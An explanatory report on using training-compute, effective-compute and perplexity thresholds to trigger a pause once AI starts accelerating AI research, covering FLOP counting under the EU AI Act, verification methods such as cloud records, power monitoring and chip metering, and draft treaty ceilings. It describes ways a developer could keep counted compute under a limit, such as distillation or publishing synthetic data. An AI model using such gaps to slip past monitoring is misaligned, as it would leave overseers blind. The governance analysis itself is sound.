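# Compute and Effective-Compute Thresholds as Triggers for Pausing Recursive Self-Improvement

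## What are compute thresholds, and what is recursive self-improvement?

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. A developer whose training run passes the limit must meet some requirement, such as reporting to a regulator. Stricter proposals would require the developer to stop. Several laws already contain compute thresholds. A newer idea is to use one to trigger a pause. AI companies would continue until AI begins to speed up its own development, then slow down or stop together.

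An agreement like that needs a signal that people outside the companies can observe, but nothing directly measures whether AI is accelerating AI research. Outsiders may be able to observe indirect signs, such as chip purchases, electricity use, model releases and test scores. Computing power is the obvious candidate because it is the easiest to count, but the amount used may not change when the acceleration starts.

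### Counting computation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures total work, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 FLOP per second would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to produce a model's weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. It excludes much of what an AI company does with its chips. Experimental compute is used for the many trials and tests that inform researchers' work without producing the released model. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, whether the model is answering a customer or working as a researcher inside the company.

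Developers also learn to get more out of each FLOP. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. They use a simple measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They add that a fuller account would consider what models can do beyond predicting text, and whether the gain is the same for small and large models. The factor therefore depends on which capability is measured and at what scale.

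Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. It equals the compute that base-year methods would have needed for the same result. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as the base year's. Its effective compute is 4 x 10^25 FLOP. A law that limits raw training compute to 2 x 10^25 FLOP would allow this run, which uses half the limit, even though base-year methods would have needed twice the limit to train an equally capable model.

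### What "recursive self-improvement" covers

Cunningham and colleagues trace the popularity of the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly its origin, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008, which extended a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Writers still disagree about what the phrase covers. On the loosest definition, a technology improves itself recursively whenever it contributes to its own improvement, which almost any technology does. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a much stricter definition: an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Scientific American's report on that piece, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, uses a slightly looser definition, systems that build their successors "with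 little human input".

Anthropic and its chief executive have used the phrase in both ways within a few months. In June, Anthropic used it to mean full autonomy and wrote, "We are not there yet". In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applied it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this "is starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are compatible because they are about different things. But a treaty that said only "the parties shall pause when recursive self-improvement begins" would have required an immediate pause under the September usage, while under the June usage it would not yet require one.

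Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase for this reason and define narrower terms instead. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs, and AI has long had such loops. *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company with such AI might still employ people, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. An *intelligence explosion* means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

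Self-sustaining acceleration is easy to confuse with an explosion, but two simple equations show the difference. Let x be the level of AI capability. If x starts above 1 and dx/dt = x ln x, its growth rate is ln x, which rises with x, so progress accelerates without outside help, but x remains finite at every future time. If instead dx/dt = x^2 and x starts at 1, then x = 1/(1 - t), which has no finite value at t = 1. Both equations describe self-sustaining acceleration, but only the second describes a literal explosion. No physical system reaches infinity, so the explosion is best read as a property of the model, which must break down before t = 1.

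Full automation of AI research and self-sustaining acceleration are separate, and either could happen without the other. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", but Cunningham and colleagues reply that one may not follow. A fully automated laboratory can slow down if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, or if research runs short of chips or data. Acceleration could also become self-sustaining while people still choose the experiments, because the condition they derive for it depends on the strength of the feedback loops. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough, though they appear to be strengthening.

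The trigger for a pause should probably come earlier than any of this, when AI is measurably speeding up AI research. That speed-up might not last, in which case the pause would have come sooner than necessary. But waiting for proof that the acceleration sustains itself would mean waiting until it was well under way.

### Proxy triggers, direct triggers and their errors

A direct trigger depends on the event itself, here a measured speed-up of AI research caused by AI, while a proxy trigger depends on something that tends to accompany the event. For example, a town could sound its flood siren when the river reaches a certain height, which is a direct trigger, or when a certain amount of rain has fallen upstream, which is a proxy. Using training compute as a proxy assumes that the models able to speed up research will be the ones that took the most computation to train.

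Either kind of trigger can produce a false alarm, by firing when self-improvement has not begun, or a missed onset, by failing to fire when it has.

A training-compute threshold can produce both false alarms and missed detections. A company might buy twice as many chips and train a model with twice the FLOP, while its researchers work just as they did the year before. If that run crosses the threshold, the alarm is false. Or a company's AI agents might discover a training method that needs half the compute. The company then trains a better model with the same FLOP as last time, so its measured training compute does not increase. The agents' labour uses inference compute, and their trial runs use experimental compute, neither of which counts towards the released model's total.

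Lowering a compute threshold helps catch the onset of recursive self-improvement only if training compute rises when AI starts to speed up research. In that case, a lower threshold triggers at an earlier stage. If training compute does not rise at that point, a lower threshold only triggers sooner for unrelated reasons, which adds false alarms without improving detection.

Direct triggers have the right target, but they depend on how well someone can measure it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.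 The poll would have triggered a rule that starts a pause when researchers report a threefold gain, even though the true gain may have been less than threefold.

A company's progress may speed up because AI is doing the research or because the company has bought more chips and hired more people, and usually all of these happen together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing capacity, and to a lesser extent to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He may well be right, but a direct trigger would depend on this kind of judgement, and a company with a reason to keep going could credit the chips instead of AI. Outside measurement helps, and some now exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that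 Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Missing the onset of recursive self-improvement uses up time that the pause was meant to provide. A false alarm stops useful work, and Anthropic warns that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". People who worry mostly about losing control of AI will therefore accept more false alarms than people who worry mostly about a rival overtaking them.

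### The calls of 2026

This became a practical question in 2026, when AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. It said a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it proposed no trigger. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures according to Fortune (2026). The letter, as quoted on Willison's weblog, asked the U.S. government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It didn't say when those tools should be used. On 3 September five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to set up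 a jointly negotiated and independently verifiable pacing framework immediately. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to setting a condition when it says the effort should end only once progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. Amodei's September essay followed with a three-step plan: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments. The second step includes limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", but the plan doesn't specify a number or event that would bring them into force.

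Two proposals from November are more definite. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, writes that the wait starts with a "significantly more capable" frontier model. It applies to every such model whether or not research has sped up, so nobody has to detect the onset of recursive self-improvement. But someone still has to decide which models are significantly more capable, and that requires a measure of capability.

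The wait may also do rather little to delay superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Any errors in the forecasting model would affect these figures, but the reason for them is plausible enough without it.

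Pachocki had made the other proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so lower is better. Exame reports that the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. The range is an extrapolation, and he does not propose it as the limit.

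Perplexity is also an imperfect proxy. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120 units, the error per token is 1.0 for a model that splits the passage into 120 tokens and 0.75 for one that splits it into 160. The second model then looks much closer to any fixed limit. Exame notes that improvements made after the initial training on text may also leave the measured perplexity unchanged, which would be another way to miss an onset.

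Even so, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" for pacing, because a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from gains in compute efficiency rather than from more compute (post reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

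## How is training compute counted, and who can check the count?

A developer can calculate a model's training compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used to train it. Both methods take a few minutes of arithmetic. Deciding which computation to include in the total is harder, and convincing a rival that the total is true is harder still.

### Two ways to count

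The first method starts from the model's design. When a model predicts the next token, each of its parameters, or weights, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the total is about 6 x parameters x training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU law that places duties on developers whose models pass certain compute limits. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

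6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13) ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the calculation should include only these active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, counting the full trillion overstates the compute twentyfold.

Model size alone is a poor guide to training compute. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 x 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 x 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

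The second method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run in seconds, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They never reach 100%, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

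10^5 x 10^15 x 0.4 x (7.8 x 10^6) ≈ 3.1 x 10^26 FLOP

Utilisation is usually the least certain of these numbers. The same cluster would have done 2.3 x 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 x 10^26 at 50%. Peak speed also depends on the number format, since chips work faster in less precise formats. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the calculation has to use the peak speed for the format used in the run.

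The two methods should roughly agree, but a meter on the hardware can record more operations than an honest developer declares. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and have the chips calculate them again later. The European Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of their count, even though the chips still perform it.

A developer may use any method to estimate training compute if it judges the result accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A company that reports 8 x 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 x 10^25, which is over the EU's main threshold of 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that the exact method is not critical, because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, 30% is roughly ten weeks of growth. That margin hardly matters for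 a law that decides who must file a report, but it matters more for a pause, since ten weeks is about as long as the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes.

### What belongs in the total

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and everything the developer does to the model afterwards.

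Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. Scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, describe pre-training. In their experience, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting after each round would be a burden. But they report that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They can accept that gap because they would use compute only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model's abilities. A pause that relied on compute alone would have no such tests to catch what the filter missed.

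Reinforcement learning makes the 1% figure hard to rely on. During it, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 x 10^24 FLOP. The model then generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which adds 10^24. The developer trains it on 1 trillion of those tokens, which adds 6 x 10^23. The total is 1.06 x 10^25, which is over the EU limit of 10^25, but it falls below the limit if the discarded attempts do not count.

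The EU rules probably count the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The European Commission asks developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but it covers a similar case, synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used for all 100 counts. The annex excludes compute used to train reward models, which score attempts. It has no rule on compute used to run reward models or the simulated computers and websites in which a model practises, so two honest developers could count these differently.

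The synthetic-data rule also exempts compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the public internet. Read literally, this odd exception would let a developer publish its own synthetic dataset and then leave the compute used to make it out of the total.

Developers need not count compute used for exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data either, where these improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission presumably wanted to spare developers from adding up years of trial runs. But when AI agents run the experiments and draw the conclusions, the lessons are no longer learnt only by humans, and the general rule would seem to require counting the compute. That would make the EU count more sensitive to automated research than the Commission probably intended, though a developer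 could argue that a human still read the results. When a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the work done since that copy leaves no trace in the final weights, and the annex does not settle whether it counts.

The European Commission counts compute more strictly for merged models than for distilled ones. If a developer merges the weights of two models that each took 6 x 10^24 FLOP, the Commission adds the two figures, and the total of 1.2 x 10^25 is over the limit. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the parent. The parent's training doesn't count towards the smaller model's total, so a model distilled with 5 x 10^24 FLOP is under the limit even if its parent took 5 x 10^25. The parent has its own total, but the AI Act covers models that companies place on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to internal use that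 is essential to providing a product or service. A pause would most need to cover models kept inside a company to do AI research, and it isn't obvious that they would qualify.

Under the GPAI guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The modifier often cannot know how much compute the original training used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines supply fallback thresholds for modifiers who can neither know nor estimate that figure.

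These rules do not seem to have changed since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, once to 28 April and once to 18 July, but describes provisions from the 2025 text. The European Commission's official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025, so the law firm probably got the year wrong. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has also issued separate answers on how classification relates to compute. The Commission has kept the right to amend the guidelines and expects its list of exclusions to change as the technology does.

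### Testing the case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is cheap to measure, that a developer can know it before training, and that outsiders can verify it. They also argue that a developer cannot easily reduce it without making the model less capable, and that it rises with cost and, roughly, with risk.

A developer can easily measure its training compute because its engineers already have the numbers, whereas a serious test of what a model can do takes specialists and time. Choices about how to count reinforcement learning and synthetic data make the result less exact, but a written rule can settle most of them. Companies would need to agree on such a rule before setting a threshold.

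The claim that compute can be known in advance is also largely right, because large runs tie up tens of thousands of chips and companies plan them closely. The EU relies on this when it requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the limit. This is probably compute's most useful feature for a pause, because it allows someone to stop a run before the model exists, which a test score does not. Compute is harder to predict after pre-training, since a developer can continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving. The European Commission treats the developer's later work as part of the same model, so a total that started well under the limit can eventually pass it.

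With the same architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a weaker model. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, but they regard this as natural progress, not evasion. That distinction makes sense for a law aimed at evasion, but if AI agents found methods that need less compute, a pause trigger would miss them whether or not they count as evasion. A developer can also lower the official total by distilling a model or publishing its synthetic data, even if it uses the same chips for the same number of hours.

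Cost closely tracks compute but is of limited use as evidence. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run of a 10^26 FLOP model costs about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price for renting chips. If a company spends billions of dollars a year on computing, an auditor would struggle to tell from its accounts whether it had done one such run or two.

The link between compute and risk is the weakest part of the case, as they acknowledge when they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, which tends to increase risk, but none of these steps is exact. In a pause trigger, compute has to stand for something narrower than risk, the ability to speed up AI research, which the scaling laws do not measure.

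### Who can verify the figure

An agreement between rivals depends on the remaining claim, that outsiders can verify compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's model or data. This is an important advantage over capability tests, which may require access to secrets. But they are describing what verification could offer. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulation has so far relied on figures developers report themselves. He reviewed 20 hardware-based methods for governing AI and rated how close each was to use. Five bear directly on counting compute.

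| Method | What it can show | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Chip types, chip-hours, power and network use at one company | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if it tries to evade |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
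| Power monitoring | Roughly how large a cluster is and when it is busy | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Metering inside the chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |

"Near-term" means the method needs engineering work but no basic research. How much someone can establish with any of these methods depends on who they are.

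The developer has the most information for checking the count. It can calculate the total from the parameters and tokens, calculate it again from the chip-hours, and look into any difference. But it also decides whether to label each job on its cluster as part of the final model, an experiment or work for customers, so its figure can be precise and still misleading.

An auditor with access to the company's records can redo both calculations. Suppose the developer declares the 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP model from the first example, and the site's records show that the 100,000-chip cluster from the second was busy for 90 days. The cluster did about 3.1 x 10^26 FLOP, so the declared model leaves about 2.7 x 10^26 FLOP unexplained. The developer may have used the rest to run experiments, serve customers, or train a second model that it didn't declare. To confirm one model's total, the auditor has to establish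 what all the other chips were doing and that there is no other cluster elsewhere. Cloud records are weak evidence of the latter, because each provider's records cover only that provider, and a customer can split its work among several. They also miss the data centres that AI companies run for themselves.

Classification software would help distinguish training runs from other large jobs. Ansari reports that researchers have trained such software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But if 50 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across providers. Reinforcement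 learning is probably harder to recognise, because a model generating practice attempts does much the same work as a model answering customers.

The EU's AI Office has some of an auditor's powers. Developers must document the computing resources and energy they used and provide the records on request, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. The Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one group of requests about safety, security and monitoring and another about copyright and training data, so compute does not seem to have been a focus. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. But an evaluation measures what a model can do now, and two models with the same abilities may have been trained with very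 different amounts of compute.

A rival state has neither the logs nor a right to ask for them, so it must start with what it can see from outside. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips would draw about 140 megawatts, more than 900 times as much, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling and other equipment. Infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared site, and the site's power use gives a rough upper limit on its computing capacity. A developer would need about 32,000 chips like those in the earlier example to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, so a much smaller site could not do it alone in that time.

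Power use is weak evidence of what a larger site is doing, because the site draws similar power whether its chips are training a new model, running AI researchers or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

A rival would learn more from inspection, because visitors could count the chips, check their serial numbers, and compare the power meter readings with what the host had declared. This requires the host's consent but no new technology. However, it mainly establishes how much computing capacity the host has. Chips keep no readable record of past computations, so inspectors would still depend on the host's logs to find out how the chips had been used.

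Secure meters inside the chips could fill that gap. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track operations, but they were designed for finding faults and the host's own software can access them, so they are hard to trust. Engineers have proposed more secure designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area, and another puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters and leaves. Neither exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, enough chips would be in place by late 2031 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2034.

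The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are therefore the least ready. Ansari proposes settling for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than requiring tamper-proof hardware. That seems a reasonable standard. But even a perfect meter would record only how many operations a chip had performed, and someone would still have to establish which operations trained which model.

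### The missing numbers of 2026

There are no good public training compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026. Their developers generally do not publish parameter counts, training tokens or chip-hours, and neither formula works without them. The problem predates 2026 and also affects models well below the frontier. When the EU guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. So for more than a third of the candidates, outside experts could not tell whether training compute exceeded 10^23 FLOP.

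An outsider can guess the inputs from a model's speed, its price and what is known of its developer's chips, but the errors in those guesses multiply. Suppose the evidence suggests between 200 and 800 billion active parameters and between 10 and 40 trillion tokens. Training compute would then be between 1.2 x 10^25 and 1.9 x 10^26 FLOP, a sixteenfold range, before adding any reinforcement learning. If compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year, that range covers two years of growth, compared with ten weeks for the 30% margin the EU allows developers.

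The figures are missing because companies keep them secret, so their absence doesn't show that compute is hard to measure. A company could easily publish its numbers. Competitors could then dispute them, but couldn't check them without access to the company's records.

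## Which compute limits exist or have been proposed, and what are they for?

A limit on training compute can work as a filter, a signal or a ceiling. A filter selects models for closer examination. A signal starts a pause by all the companies in an agreement when a training run passes the limit. A ceiling prohibits runs above the limit from the first day, to prevent anyone from training a model capable of driving recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers could use the same figure, say 10^26 FLOP, for any of these purposes, but a figure that works well as a filter can be useless as a signal.

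The main compute thresholds in law are filters, and those in plans to halt AI development are nearly all ceilings. Very few people have proposed a signal, even though a pause triggered by the start of self-improvement would need one.

### The filters in law

| Law | Limit | What a developer above it must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
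| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its limit has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Ansari notes that the US order also required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking bandwidth. The two state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws followed SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed.

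According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the US order addressed models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. The state laws also address catastrophic harm. Nobody chose any of these numbers to detect AI-driven research. A model that can do an AI researcher's job might well pass 10^26 FLOP, but models that can't do that job might pass it too.

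The laws also leave out inference compute, which a company uses when AI does its research. A second paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), compared the EU Act, the US order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference. The state thresholds likewise depend on training compute. A company could run 100,000 copies of one model as researchers without moving any closer to a legal limit.

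Using more compute at inference can also help a weaker model do a stronger model's work. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can try many times or reason for longer. In such a case, a developer could reach a capability that worries regulators while staying far below the training-compute threshold meant to detect it.

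A filter can still be useful despite errors like these if other checks follow it, as Heim and Koessler propose. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing. If it misses a dangerous one, regulators may still learn of the danger through an incident report or an evaluation.

### How many models the filters will catch

The legal thresholds will catch many more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many released models will have passed each limit by the end of 2028:

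| Limit | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They began with the total compute used for AI. One source suggested that this total grows 3.4-fold each year, and another suggested 6.3-fold. They combined the two into a rate of about 4.1-fold by giving the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of all training compute.

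The dataset covers only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or widely used, so the true count is probably higher. But EU or US law will not apply to some of the models because their developers offer them only elsewhere. The forecast also leaves out models that companies never release, which could include the ones doing AI research.

The forecast creates a staffing problem for regulators and a more serious problem for anyone hoping to use these limits as signals of self-improvement. Kumar and Manning assume only that investment keeps growing and chips keep improving roughly as they have been. Their model does not include AI speeding up AI research, yet it still predicts dozens of crossings of 10^26 FLOP. A crossing would therefore be weak evidence that self-improvement had begun.

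They also tested a limit that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a regulator who can examine about 15 models annually. It would be useless as a signal of recursive self-improvement, because the largest run always qualifies, whether people or AI did the research behind it.

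### Where the proposed ceilings sit

Proposals for a halt use compute limits more strictly. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. The ban would cover developing, possessing and using these systems, so it would also apply to models companies had already trained. Miotti calls both numbers "imperfect proxies" and proposes that governments review the ban's limit at least once a year.

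The most detailed ceiling comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. Its rules depend on the size of the training run:

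| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds an AI system that could automate AI research. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training compute instead. They expected models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe with 2025 methods, and they wanted some margin in case methods improved. This limit is below the roughly 3 x 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025.

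The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training deals with models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't take those copies back, but they might prevent anyone from using a large cluster to improve them.

The draft ties these numbers to a limit on hardware. Anyone who has chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A group with 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. So people could train small models without supervision, but a secret run above the ceiling would be very slow unless someone hid a larger cluster.

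What a compute limit covers depends partly on how it defines a FLOP. Miotti's treaty defines it as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training in shorter formats, so a company could argue that little of its training counts. Scher and colleagues count the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would set the ceiling a thousand times higher. He first argued for a halt in Aguirre (2023), *Close the Gates*, and expanded the argument in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*. The later version would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, starting with a pause on larger runs. It would also make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI liable for any harm it did, even without negligence, but models at or below a tenth of the caps could qualify for an exemption.

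A cap on running speed is unusual because it limits the compute that AIs would use to do research. But 10^20 FLOP per second is a high limit. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, so at that speed it could in theory produce 100 million tokens per second, enough for a million copies each working at 100 tokens per second. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, a company could run 100,000 AI researchers without exceeding the cap. The cap might prevent a very large system from thinking very fast, but it would not prevent AI from doing much of a laboratory's research.

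Aguirre's way of counting training compute may be more useful than his cap on speed. *Keep the Future Human* proposes counting all the computation that could have affected a model's output, including the work of earlier AI models that helped produce its inputs. The count would continue back through those models until it reached a point where a human had made a significant change. If AI agents used 10^26 FLOP to generate and select training data, that compute would count towards the new model's total. As AI did more of the work, the total would rise even if the final training run stayed the same size.

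The rule about human changes is the weak point. A company could have an employee edit the agents' output and then argue that the earlier computation no longer counts. An auditor would have to trace every input and decide which edits were significant. That is much harder than multiplying parameters by tokens.

### Why the ceilings come with other bans

If a treaty limits only compute, better methods will gradually let developers build more capable models under the same ceiling. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

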